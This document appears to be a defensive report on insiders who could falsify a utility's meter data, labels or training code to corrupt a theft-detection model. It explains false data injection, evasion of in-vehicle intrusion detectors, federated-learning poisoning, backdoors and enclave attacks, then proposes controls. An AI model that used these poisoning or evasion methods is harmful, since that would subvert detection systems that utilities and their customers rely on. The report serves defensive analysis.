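A contractor could be harder to catch than an engineer because the contractor might deliver only the finished model, while an engineer's edits may remain in the utility's own code records. The utility's list of who has access therefore needs to include any contractor that trains its models, the people who run its storage, and the suppliers of its compilers and chips.

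## Estimating what control of devices makes possible

Technicians, customers and the meter supplier can all falsify the readings that the trained theft-detection model receives. If the utility uses federated learning, they can also influence training through the updates that the meters send.

The share of devices an insider controls can understate what they could do. A technician who services only 2% of the meters controls the theft model's entire input for any of those 4,000 homes, because the model scores each household from that household's own record. A customer has the same control over one home. The utility can make evasion harder by comparing meters with one another, because an insider then needs to control more than one.

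### False readings that agree with each other

Power companies have long compared meters in this way on the transmission grid. Their control centres use state estimation, which calculates conditions across the grid from the readings of many meters at sites such as substations. Staff rely on the result to decide, for example, whether a generator should produce more power. The error check in state estimation does the same job as a simple anomaly detector, although state estimation is not a learned model.

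Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker could change the estimate without triggering the check. They used a standard linear approximation of the grid:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *x* is a list of *n* unknown quantities, *z* is a list of *m* meter readings and *e* is the measurement error. The matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on the unknown quantities, given the layout of the grid. The control centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those implied by the estimate. If the length of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre assumes that at least one reading is bad.

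Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimate by an error *c*. They add *Hc* to the readings, which changes the best estimate to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

This is the same as the old one. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones will too, however large *c* is.

An example with three meters shows why. All three measure the same quantity, so the best estimate is the average of their readings. The true value is 10.

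| Meters that read 3 too high | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One | 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 2.45 |
| Two | 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.45 |
| Three | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

With two false meters, the accurate one has the largest residual. Many early methods removed the reading with the largest residual and repeated the check, so here they would discard the accurate meter and accept an estimate of 13. Engineers later developed methods for groups of related bad readings, but Liu and colleagues point out that these methods use the same residual test to decide whether anything is wrong. None of them would detect a change of the form *Hc*.

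The utility could run a similar check on a street. Suppose a meter on the local transformer measures the total supplied to four homes. Ignoring losses, the four household readings should add up to that total. If one home's reading is 3 kilowatt-hours too low, the sum falls 3 short. The gap disappears if someone also lowers the transformer's reading by 3 or raises a neighbour's by 3.

Liu and colleagues proved that when *m* meter readings are used to estimate *n* unknown quantities, an attacker who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always make some undetected change. The street has five readings and four unknown quantities, so two meters are enough. A customer with one meter can't do this alone, but a technician who services the whole street can. The neighbour may still notice a higher bill.

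On a larger grid, the number of meters an attacker needs depends heavily on which ones they control. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker who could choose which meters to control usually needed 10 to insert a specific error into one chosen quantity. At the weakest points of the test grids, four meters were enough to cause some error. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters needed 30% to 70% of a grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

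All of these attackers knew *H*, without which they could have calculated *Hc* only in cases as obvious as the three meters. A false data injection attack therefore requires both knowledge of the system and access to its devices, and an organisation often gives these to different people. In a longer version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) note that the grid's layout changes frequently because of maintenance and faults, and that normally only control centres have the current version. A control-room employee may know the layout but never touch a meter, while a field technician may handle meters without knowing the layout, but together they have what the attack requires. The separation is weaker on a residential street, where a technician probably knows which homes share a transformer.

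The longer paper also describes limits on the damage. The linear equations become less accurate as a grid gets larger, and experienced operators might notice that the estimate looks strange.

### Controlling part of a decision

An insider may control only some of the devices behind a decision. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, simulated a central model that makes yes-or-no decisions from the reports of 20 sensors. Their attacker controls a few sensors and can see past decisions, but doesn't know how the central model reaches them.

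The attacker trains a neural network on 2,000 past cases to predict the decision from the controlled sensors alone. In later rounds, the attacker uses the network's confidence in its prediction to decide whether to send altered readings from those sensors. Otherwise the sensors send true readings, which helps the attacker avoid detection.

With control of eight sensors, up to 83% of these attacks reversed the decision. At a slightly different confidence setting, the figure was 72%. Both figures count only rounds in which the attacker chose to act, so the attacker reversed a smaller share of all decisions.

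The simulation used random numbers in place of real sensor data, and the researchers made the sensors differ in quality. Luo and colleagues explain that the attack exploits uncertainty among the honest sensors. It would probably work less well in a system whose sensors are precise and nearly always agree.

The attack also depends on seeing past decisions, so a technician at the utility would need help from the office staff, who see every flagged address, or another source of information about the model.

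### Substitute models built from a car's own data

A device's own traffic can be such a source. The electronic units in a car, which control parts such as the engine and brakes, exchange short messages over an internal network. Most cars use a standard called the Controller Area Network (CAN), which has no built-in encryption or way to verify the sender. Each message has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. Anyone with access to the car can record this traffic through the diagnostic port that mechanics use.

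*Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* (Aloraini, Javed and Rana, 2024) studied what an attacker could do with such a recording. The attacker knows nothing about the car's intrusion detector and never sees its output, but has 988,871 normal messages. They add 587,521 messages from a flood attack, which is easy to imitate because messages with the lowest identifiers take priority on the network. They then train a substitute model to tell the two sets apart.

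The attacker knows every detail of the substitute, so they can calculate small changes to a message that make the substitute misclassify it. Models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, and the attacker relies on this to fool the real detector too. The attacker changes only the data bytes, because altering the identifier or the length could stop the message from working.

The researchers tested the altered messages on a simple neural network and on MTH-IDS, a published multi-stage detector. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The largest change to any byte was 10, on a scale from 0 to 255.

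| Result on the attacker's messages | Neural network | MTH-IDS |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score before the changes | 95% | 88% |
| F1 score after the changes | 38% | 79% |
| Flood messages missed before | None | None |
| Flood messages missed after | All | None |
| Normal messages flagged before | 15% | 23% |
| Normal messages flagged after | 31% | 75% |

The paper's summary says the F1 score for MTH-IDS fell from 97% to 79%, but the 97% comes from different test data. On the same messages, the score fell from 88% to 79%. Even that comparison is a poor guide, because the researchers averaged the score over the detector's stages. In another test, the score fell to 72% although there were fewer false alarms. The counts of misjudged messages are easier to interpret.

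MTH-IDS caught the whole flood because its decision trees detect floods by the identifier, which the attacker had to leave unchanged. A defender can benefit by basing decisions on features that an insider cannot change.

Some features of the experiment probably favoured the attacker. The attacker's normal messages came from the same public dataset as the detectors' training data, so they may have resembled that data more closely than a real attacker's recording would. Both detectors also made many mistakes before the attack, flagging 15% and 23% of normal messages, which would make them useless in a car.

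A second paper, *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems* (Aloraini and Javed, 2024), shows what an attacker with complete knowledge could do. The attacks altered normal messages to make five detectors raise false alarms. Before the changes, the detectors flagged almost no normal messages. Afterwards, the most successful attack made a neural network flag 39% of them and a single decision tree flag 89%. A technique designed for decision trees was especially effective against the tree-based detectors. It had achieved nothing in the other study because the substitute tree could recognise a flood by its identifier, which left the attacker no useful byte to change. An engineer who can read the real model avoids this problem because they don't need a substitute.

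### False alarms as an attack

An insider can cause false alarms just by making something normal look suspicious, without sending a malicious message or stealing electricity. In a car, a false alarm could trigger an automatic response that endangers the passengers, and after repeated false alarms the driver could start to ignore real ones.

The two papers from 2024 suggest that such alarms are easy to cause, but *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) found the opposite. Hossain and Moriano tested five types of detector on a different dataset, changing each byte by at most 5. In every test, the detectors flagged fewer than 2% of the altered normal messages.

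Hiding an attack was much easier. In one scenario, false messages turn on a car's reversing lights. A decision tree missed 273 of 15,195 such messages before the changes and 14,433 (95%) afterwards. A more robust ensemble of trees missed 7,644, or about half.

The 95% figure may overstate the danger, because some of the "missed attacks" may have been harmless. The researchers altered the messages' data bytes. A flood does the same harm whatever its data bytes contain, because it works through its identifiers. But a false reversing-light message depends on its data bytes, and the researchers did not check whether the altered messages would still turn on the lights.

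The paper also reports that a neural network missed 100% of altered messages in an attack on the engine temperature reading, but there were only six such messages. The network had already missed all 88 unaltered ones, so the result shows that the detector was bad and provides no evidence about the attack.

Neither group tested why their results on false alarms differ. One possible reason is the share of attacks in the training data, which was 14% in the 2024 papers and 3.2% in the newer one. A model trained on data with few attacks tends to classify doubtful cases as normal. If this explains the difference, an attacker could more easily make the utility's model miss a theft than flag an honest customer, since thefts made up only 2% of its training data.

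An attacker could still benefit from causing false alarms. Suppose a technician altered 2,000 meters so that the model flagged those homes. The ten inspectors, each visiting five homes a day, would need 40 working days to check them all. Thieves elsewhere would be less likely to be caught during that time.

The visits could also damage the next model. The inspectors would correctly record the 2,000 households as honest, which could add as many as 10,000 theft-like records labelled "honest" to the training data. The model might then stop flagging some real thieves, as with undetected meter fraud, but here every label would be correct. The technician risks someone noticing that all 2,000 homes have the same technician.

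### When devices take part in training

In federated learning, every device is an insider to the training process. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the devices. Each one trains the model on its own data and returns an update, which is the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received. The server then averages the updates:

*θ*(new) = *θ*(old) + *η* × (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) / *n*

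Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the updates from *n* devices, and *η* sets the step size. Because the data stays on the devices, the server can't check it for errors.

A plain average gives a single device unlimited influence. Suppose four honest devices send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter, and a fifth sends −20. The average is −3.2, so the dishonest device has reversed the direction of the update. Researchers have proposed many robust rules that limit this influence. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of these rules when training an image classifier on 1,000 devices with differing data and no attack.

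| Rule | How it works | Result for the five updates | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Adds all updates and divides by their number | −3.2 | 86.6% |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 0.97 | 86.6% |
| Norm-bounding | Shrinks large updates to a limit (here 1.5), then averages | 0.5 | 86.6% |
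| Krum | Keeps only the update closest to its neighbours | 1.0 | 46.9% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they control on a device. Some can only falsify its data, like a customer who rigs a meter. The device then trains correctly on false readings, so it can send only an update that some set of readings would produce. Others control the device's software and can send any update, including −20. They also see the current model whenever the server selects one of their devices. Attestation, in which a device proves cryptographically what software it is running, could expose the second kind of attacker but not the first.

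Their main argument was that earlier researchers had greatly exaggerated the threat. Some published attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 25% of the devices. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 0.1% a realistic maximum for attackers who falsify data and 0.01% for those who alter updates. They tested these shares against plain averaging:

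| Data | Accuracy with no attack | False data on 0.1% of devices | Altered updates from 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Altered updates did more damage than false data in all three tests, although they came from a tenth as many devices. With robust rules, attackers who controlled 1% of the devices reduced accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Simple rules such as norm-bounding protected the model about as well as complicated ones. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked against false data.

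These results are reassuring about outsiders, but the reasoning behind the limits of 0.1% and 0.01% doesn't apply to insiders. Shejwalkar and colleagues based those limits partly on cost. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each or break into other people's, avoid security software, and perhaps pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. A technician doesn't have to do any of this, because the utility provides the access and the tools.

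The paper mentions an insider at the company that makes the app, who might reach a double-digit percentage of devices, but sets this case aside because such a person would probably control the server too. The utility's technician falls between a realistic outsider and this insider, with access to far more devices than the outsider but no control of the server.

The paper's conclusion about training between organisations has a similar gap. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data was completely ineffective in this setting. They did not expect altered updates to be a major risk either, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. But those professionals are the insiders, and if ten utilities trained a shared model with each company as one participant, an engineer who maintained the software at one of them would control 10% of the updates.

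### Why different data weakens robust rules

Robust rules work best when honest devices send similar updates, because a dishonest update then stands out. But devices in the Internet of Things often have very different data. A bakery uses most of its electricity before dawn, and a holiday home uses almost none for months, so their meters would send different updates even if both were honest.

An attacker can hide within this variation. A method called Little Is Enough, which Shejwalkar and colleagues describe, starts from the average of the honest updates and moves a small distance away:

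*u*(attack) = *u*(average) + *zσ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the honest updates, and *z* is a number the attacker chooses so that the result doesn't look unusual. The more the honest updates vary, the further the attacker can move.

The following example uses one dishonest device that sends an update one standard deviation below the average.

| | Similar devices | Different devices |
|---|---|---|
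| Honest updates | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | −1, 0, 2, 3 |
| Honest average and median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 1.58 |
| Dishonest update | 0.93 | −0.58 |
| New average | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| New median | 1.0 | 0 |

Among the dissimilar devices, the dishonest update isn't the lowest, so the server has no obvious basis for rejecting it. It moves the median from 1.0 to 0, further than it moves the average. The effect would be smaller with more devices, but the attacker could still move the median further than among similar devices.

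To use this method, an attacker has to estimate how honest updates vary. A technician could do this by calculating what the 4,000 meters they control would have sent without tampering, so controlling many meters also helps the attacker learn what honest updates look like.

Robust rules can also harm honest minorities. Krum's accuracy of 46.9% without any attack shows how much accuracy a model can lose when the server ignores most of the updates. A theft-detection model would be especially vulnerable, because only 2% of the utility's records show theft. A rule that discards unusual updates might discard the ones the model needs to learn to recognize theft.

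Researchers who build intrusion detectors have to deal with this variation. In *Detection of Cyberattacks in In-Vehicle Networks Using a Hierarchical Federated Learning Framework*, Althunayyan (2025) simulated federated training of a detector for cars and varied how much the participants' data differed. In the framework, several regional servers each combine updates from their own participants, and a central server combines the results. This avoids dependence on a single server, but it changes what share of the updates an insider controls.

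### What 2% of the meters allows

The importance of the technician's 4,000 meters depends on which devices each attack has to outnumber or imitate.

| Attack | What the attacker needed | What the technician has |
|---|---|---|
| False data injection | Two of the five meters in the street example, and knowledge of how they are related | Often all the household meters on a street |
| Reversing a shared decision | 8 of 20 sensors, and sight of past decisions | Perhaps all the meters behind a local decision, but no sight of past decisions |
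| Substitute model | Recorded normal data and imitation attacks | Readings from 4,000 meters |
| Federated learning with plain averaging | 0.01% to 0.1% of devices, or 20 to 200 meters | 20 to 200 times as many |
| Federated learning with a robust rule | More than 1% of devices to do much general damage in most tests | 2% of devices |

A substitute theft model would probably be less accurate than the one for cars. The technician could imitate theft by copying honest readings and lowering them, much as the car's attacker imitated a flood. But the car detectors mainly used the raw contents of each message, while the theft model uses features that the technician doesn't know. The technician would also have to wait for inspections to find out how well the substitute worked.

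In federated learning, the technician's influence also depends on how often the server selects their meters. If the utility picked 50 of the 200,000 meters at random for each round, at least one of the technician's meters would be included in 64% of rounds. An outsider with 20 meters would take part in about 0.5% of rounds, and a customer with one meter would take part in one round out of 4,000.

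Plain averaging would therefore be unsafe if the technician could alter the meters' software. A robust rule, such as a trimmed mean, would be safer. If it dropped the two highest and two lowest values, it would remove the technician's extreme updates in about 92% of rounds. In the other 8%, the server would have selected three or more of the technician's meters, but any extreme updates that remained would be a small part of the 46 values averaged.

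This estimate assumes that the technician's meters are a random 2% of each group, which might not be true with regional servers. If the utility used 50 servers and each covered one technician's area, the technician would control every device on one server. No robust rule could protect that server, because it would have no honest updates to compare with the false ones. The central server would receive one false result out of 50, which is still 2%, but the technician could fully control a model used only in that region.

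The meter supplier has this advantage everywhere. It could change what all 200,000 meters send with one software update, and every robust rule depends on many honest devices.

The evidence is weakest for backdoors, the attack a bribed technician would be most likely to choose. A technician who wants to protect a few customers would prefer a backdoor, which can work with far less poisoned data than a general attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that reduce accuracy for everyone, and none of their three tests used readings from connected devices. The finding that 1% of devices did little damage therefore doesn't show that the utility would be safe from a technician who controls 2%.

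## Restricting what one person can change

The utility can't remove all of this access, because technicians have to open meters and inspectors have to label records. But it can limit how much one person can change alone or without leaving evidence, at every step from the meter to the released model.

### Signed readings

A meter can sign each reading with a secret key stored inside it. The signature is a number calculated from the key and the reading, and the utility can check it with a matching public key. If anyone changes the reading later, the check fails. The meter has to sign the time as well, or someone could replace this week's readings with copies from a week when the house was empty.

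Signing readings at the meter prevents anyone who handles them later, such as the telecoms company, from altering them. It also restricts the service account that copies readings into the training set, but only if the training program checks the signatures again. If the utility discards the signatures after checking them on arrival, that account can still change readings from all 200,000 meters.

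The main difficulty is managing 200,000 keys. A method that needs fewer resources is for each meter to share a secret key with the server. Anyone who can read the server's copies of the keys can then forge readings, so the server's administrators gain a power they didn't have before.

A signature proves who sent a record but doesn't prove that the record is true. The altered meters in Puerto Rico would have signed their false readings correctly, because the tampering happened before the readings would have been signed. A bribed inspector can also sign a false label.

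| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | This meter's key signed this number | Whether the meter measured all the electricity |
| Label | This inspector's key signed this label | Whether the inspector visited the house or told the truth |
| Training code | This engineer's key signed this version | Whether the code plants a backdoor |
| Model | The release key signed this file | Whether the model is safe to use |

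Records of where data came from have the same limit. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) cautions that such metadata alone can't establish whether content is "true". Signatures still help when an authorised person submits false data, because an investigator can use them to identify that person and check their other records.

### Attestation

Attestation lets a utility detect altered software on a meter. When the meter starts, a protected part of its chip calculates a hash of the software, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The utility's server sends the meter a random number, and the chip signs the number and the hash together so that the meter can't reuse an old answer. The server then compares the hash with those of approved versions.

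If the server rejects meters that fail a software check, technicians and customers can no longer run altered software unnoticed. This would matter most in federated learning, because a dishonest technician could then only falsify data, which is a weaker attack than altering updates.

Remote attestation doesn't detect a wire that bypasses the meter, and it detects changed settings only if the hash covers them. It also doesn't limit what the meter supplier can change, because the supplier writes the software on the approved list. The utility may have to wait for new meters, because older ones may lack a suitable chip. It must also update the list before every software release, or the server will reject meters running the legitimate new version.

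### What protected processor enclaves can and can't do

Secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor, extend the same idea to servers. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and attestation lets a remote user check which program is running inside. The NSA recommends enclaves for processing AI data. If the utility trained its model in an enclave on a rented server, the cloud company's administrators should not be able to read household records or change the model during training. The utility's own engineers could still do both, because they choose the program that runs inside.

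Researchers have since shown that physical access can defeat this protection. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, in which the attacker observes data passing between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them make programs running outside any enclave appear protected. They also extracted secret keys from a protected program on an AMD machine.

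AMD responded that it did not plan a fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection (AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025)). In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objected that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address. According to Chuang and colleagues, the disagreement arises because chip makers designed server enclaves for data centres and relied on the operator for physical security, while many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator.

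An enclave therefore restricts an administrator who only logs in remotely much more than one who can also open the machine. The attack requires both control of the operating system and physical access, so a data centre can make it harder by giving these to different people.

The research covered server chips and doesn't show that a meter's chip would fail in the same way. But a meter can be in a customer's home for years, without the guards and cameras of a data centre. The utility should assume that someone will eventually extract a key from a meter, and should give every meter a different key so that the thief can impersonate only that one. Chuang and colleagues report that some server operators have begun to check a machine's location or to accept only listed processors.

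### Less access for less time

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its job requires. An inspector's account needs to write labels for assigned records, but doesn't need to export the whole training set. A short-lived credential is a digital pass that expires, often within hours, which limits when someone can use their access.

For example, a technician could receive a pass each morning for the meters on that day's work orders, say ten. Altering 200 meters, the number suggested earlier for a clean-label backdoor, would then take 20 working days and require a work order for every meter. Without such passes, the technician could open any of 4,000 meters at any time. However, the technician can still alter the ten meters on the list. The passes also need a network connection, so the utility would have to issue longer-lasting ones for places with poor reception.

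The same limits should apply to companies and software. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It advises operators to manage who can view or modify their data, and to find out how AI vendors use that data, especially from abroad. It also recommends recording an AI system's actions under an identity separate from ordinary user and machine accounts. At the utility, a coding agent would then need its own account instead of an engineer's login.

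CISA also prefers designs in which the operational network sends data to the AI system, but the AI system has no permanent connection back. This would prevent an engineer who controls the theft model from using its server to reach the meters and disconnect customers, which the utility can do remotely. However, any automatic response to a suspected theft would then need a separate, restricted route.

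### Separating duties

Least privilege can't restrict an engineer whose job is to edit the training code and release models, so the utility has to divide that job. One engineer could write a change, a second could review it, and a manager outside the team could approve the finished model. A release program would hold the signing key and sign a model only after both the reviewer and the manager had approved.

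Suppose each of the four engineers independently has a 1% chance of being willing to sabotage the model in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is about 4%. If an attack needs two of them, the chance falls to about 0.06%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because people recruit each other. Several Enemalta employees took part in Malta's meter fraud.

Dividing the work causes delays, particularly in a team of four when two are on holiday. The utility therefore needs an emergency procedure that lets one engineer release a model alone. It should notify the manager automatically, and the permission should expire within a day.

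Separation also fails if the second engineer approves changes without reading them, or if one engineer can switch off the approval rule. Another common mistake is to separate computers without separating the people who can access them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and model tuning, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. But an engineer with an account in every environment could still carry out the whole attack alone.

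### Double labelling

Inspectors can lie without exceeding their permissions, so another person has to check some of their labels. If the utility checks a random share *p* of all labels, the chance that *n* altered labels all escape the check is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5% check, ten altered labels escape with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A hundred altered labels escape with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. These figures depend on three assumptions:

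- The selection is random, and the utility makes it after the inspector has submitted the labels. An inspector who knew the sample in advance could label those records honestly.
- The two inspectors don't collude. The utility should assign the second inspector at random, because a bribed inspector who could choose the checker would choose an accomplice.
- The second inspector sees the error. A bypassed meter may be obvious in the customer's hallway but invisible on a chart of readings.

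The third assumption is the least realistic. If the second inspector recognises only some false labels, more of them escape:

| Altered labels | Checker recognises all errors | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 8% | 61% |

Checking 5% of the utility's 1,000,000 labels would require second opinions on 50,000 of them. Checking these from charts, at three minutes each, would take 2,500 hours, which is more than one person's working year. Visiting households instead would be impractical, because a random 5% of records would come from about 45,000 households, and the visits would take all ten inspectors about 900 working days.

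The utility could instead check charts at random and revisit only flagged households that an inspector cleared, since those labels are the most worth buying. Ten inspectors making five visits a day complete about 11,000 a year. Even if they cleared every house, revisiting one in ten would take 1,100 visits, or 22 working days for the whole team. The utility would then have an 88% chance of revisiting at least one of the bribed inspector's 20 guilty households, compared with 33% if it revisited one in 50.

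The utility could also find a false label and mistake it for an honest error. The 5% check would cover about 5,000 of each inspector's labels. If honest inspectors made mistakes on 1% of them, each would have about 50 disagreements. The bribed inspector's 100 false labels would add only about five more. Because that total would hardly stand out, the utility would have to investigate individual disagreements, especially those where a second inspector finds a theft.

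Small backdoors remain a problem because, if ten records are enough to plant one, the utility would have to check 26% of all labels for a 95% chance of checking at least one of those records. Double labelling also does little against a technician's false readings, because both inspectors would see the same misleading chart.

### Append-only records

An honest label is still vulnerable after an inspector records it. An append-only store lets people add entries but not edit or delete them. To correct a label, an inspector adds a new entry, and the old one remains. The store can link the entries with hashes:

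*h*(new) = hash(*h*(previous), new entry)

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate them all, so a person outside the engineering team should regularly save a copy of the latest hash.

The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and how it changed, so that no single party can alter the data without detection. The person who makes a revision should sign it. Before each training run, the training program should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the database. The NSA also says organisations must secure data against insider threats from the moment they acquire it.

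With such a store, engineers, database administrators and the copying account can no longer change past records unnoticed. The store does not protect against data that was false when it was entered. If the inspector records a thief as honest on the first visit, the store keeps that false entry. However, its record of who supplied each entry can later help the utility find other poisoned data.

A permanent record needs extra storage and makes deletion harder. The NSA acknowledges that organisations may need to delete old material, and a customer may have a legal right to demand it. The utility could store personal data separately and put only hashes in the permanent record.

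*Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* combines a blockchain, a tamper-resistant record shared among several computers, with access controls at each layer of a hospital's system. The access controls are useful because a permanent record doesn't by itself restrict who can write to it. A utility that trusts one outside person to hold the latest hash could get much of the same protection without a blockchain.

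### Reviewed and reproducible training

Code review makes it harder for an engineer to hide a change to the training code. The reviewer needs to check that the program works and also examine the loss function, the order of the data and any imported software. This takes time and expertise, and a reviewer can still miss a subtle backdoor.

A reproducible training run lets a second engineer check that the model came from the reviewed code. The first engineer records the exact data, code, software versions and random numbers. The second repeats the training on another computer and compares hashes of the two models. If the hashes match, nobody edited the first model's weights after training without making the same change to the second model.

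Goldwasser and colleagues built a backdoor into random features by changing only the random numbers, so repeating the run with the same tampered numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The second engineer should therefore choose the random number generator's starting value after the code is final, and both runs should use a standard generator that neither engineer can modify.

The utility has to do one extra training run a month and put some effort into making the results identical. This is harder with large neural networks, because chips that work in parallel may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The utility would then have to allow small differences, which could hide a small change to the weights.

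Some attacks go undetected even when the two models match perfectly. Both training runs would learn from the same poisoned data and carry out any malicious instruction the reviewer missed. A compromised compiler on both computers could also affect both models.

### Signed models and updates

Once the utility has approved a model, a signature prevents the people who store and deliver it from changing it unnoticed. The release program should sign the version that will run, after any conversion for a small device, because some backdoors appear only after conversion. ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they give to others. The recipient has to get the hash from somewhere other than the server that holds the file, since someone who can replace the file there can often replace the hash too.

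Meters should also refuse model versions older than the one they have. Otherwise, someone who controls the update server could reinstall an old model with a known weakness, because its signature would still be valid. The drawback is that the utility has to re-sign an old model under a new version number to return to it.

If updates needed only the supplier's signature, the supplier could change all 200,000 meters at once. The utility could require its own signature as well and send each update to 2,000 meters first. The second signature would stop the supplier from acting alone, and the trial may reveal faults before they spread. These steps would delay urgent security fixes, though, and the trial wouldn't expose software that behaves normally at first and changes its behavior later.

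### Removing access when someone leaves

The utility should close a person's accounts on the day they leave. If it is dismissing them for misconduct, it should close the accounts before telling them. It also has to change any shared passwords they knew, replace signing keys they could have copied, and collect their service tools. When someone changes jobs inside the company, the utility needs to remove their old permissions just as promptly.

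Closing an engineer's account when they leave is one of the cheapest controls, but it can cause failures if programs run under that account. Managers may then keep the account open for months. Giving each program its own account avoids the problem.

Closing a former employee's accounts doesn't take away what they know or undo changes they have already made, such as a backdoor in the training code. In Puerto Rico, the FBI suspected former employees of the meter manufacturer. If the meters' diagnostic port accepted anyone with the right equipment, closing those employees' accounts would not have stopped them from using it.

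### What laws, standards and guidance require

Many of the measures in official documents on AI security apply to dishonest staff, though most of these documents do not focus on them. Two European laws are also relevant, alongside the guidance and the ETSI standard. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) sets security rules for connected products, including software. The AI Act sets a rule on accuracy and security for high-risk AI systems, which the European Commission gives on its *Article 15* page.

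| Document | Status in December 2026 | What bears on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance on AI data | Advice since May 2025 | Protect data from insiders; sign revisions; stop training if the database fails its check |
| CISA guidance on operational technology | Voluntary since December 2025 | Guard against misuse of access and deliberate or accidental poisoning; control vendors; keep audit trails |
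| ETSI standard EN 304 223 | Adopted December 2025; national adoption due by 30 September 2026 | Least privilege, version control, audit trails and logs of user actions |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main product rules from 11 December 2027 | Access control, data integrity, activity logs and secure updates |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028 | Measures against data and model poisoning |

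The ETSI standard is useful as a checklist, but none of its provisions mentions insiders. A developer could satisfy the rule on audit trails while letting one engineer write the code, approve it and manage the trail.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on manufacturers, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A product must protect data against changes "not authorised by the user". This wording is awkward for a smart meter, because the user might be the utility or the customer who wants to falsify the readings. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the full list of technical requirements, which also include a log of access and changes that the user can opt out of. The utility should specify in its contract with the supplier that customers can't disable this log.

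The Act would do little for the utility's present meters. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from its main rules unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duties do cover older products, but they concern actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A bribed inspector's false labels would probably not qualify.

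Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that seems to exclude an engineer with permission to change the model. But the article also calls for measures against poisoning, where appropriate, and does not specify who the attacker is. A provider that defends only against outsiders is relying on a narrow reading of the rule.

The theft model may not be high-risk in any case. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July postponed the high-risk rules and narrowed the definition of a safety component. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new 2027 date. Under the narrower definition, AI functions that only assist users don't automatically qualify if their failure poses no risk to health or safety.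 A wrong theft score normally costs money or causes an unnecessary visit. The model might be high-risk if the utility let it disconnect homes automatically, since some customers depend on electrical medical equipment.

None of these documents specifically requires a second inspector to check labels. The closest is the NSA's suggestion that organisations cross-verify and fact-check data when they collect it. A utility could therefore comply with all five documents and still leave each inspector able to falsify 100,000 labels.

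### A control plan for the utility

The utility should start with cheap controls that restrict people who already have a lot of power. The costs and timings here are assumptions.

| When | Control | Change in what one person can do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | Separate logins; close unused accounts | With a shared login, an inspector could change 1,000,000 labels; now 100,000 | A few days' work |
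| First month | Second engineer and outside manager approve each release | No engineer can release a model alone, except in an emergency | About a day's delay per release |
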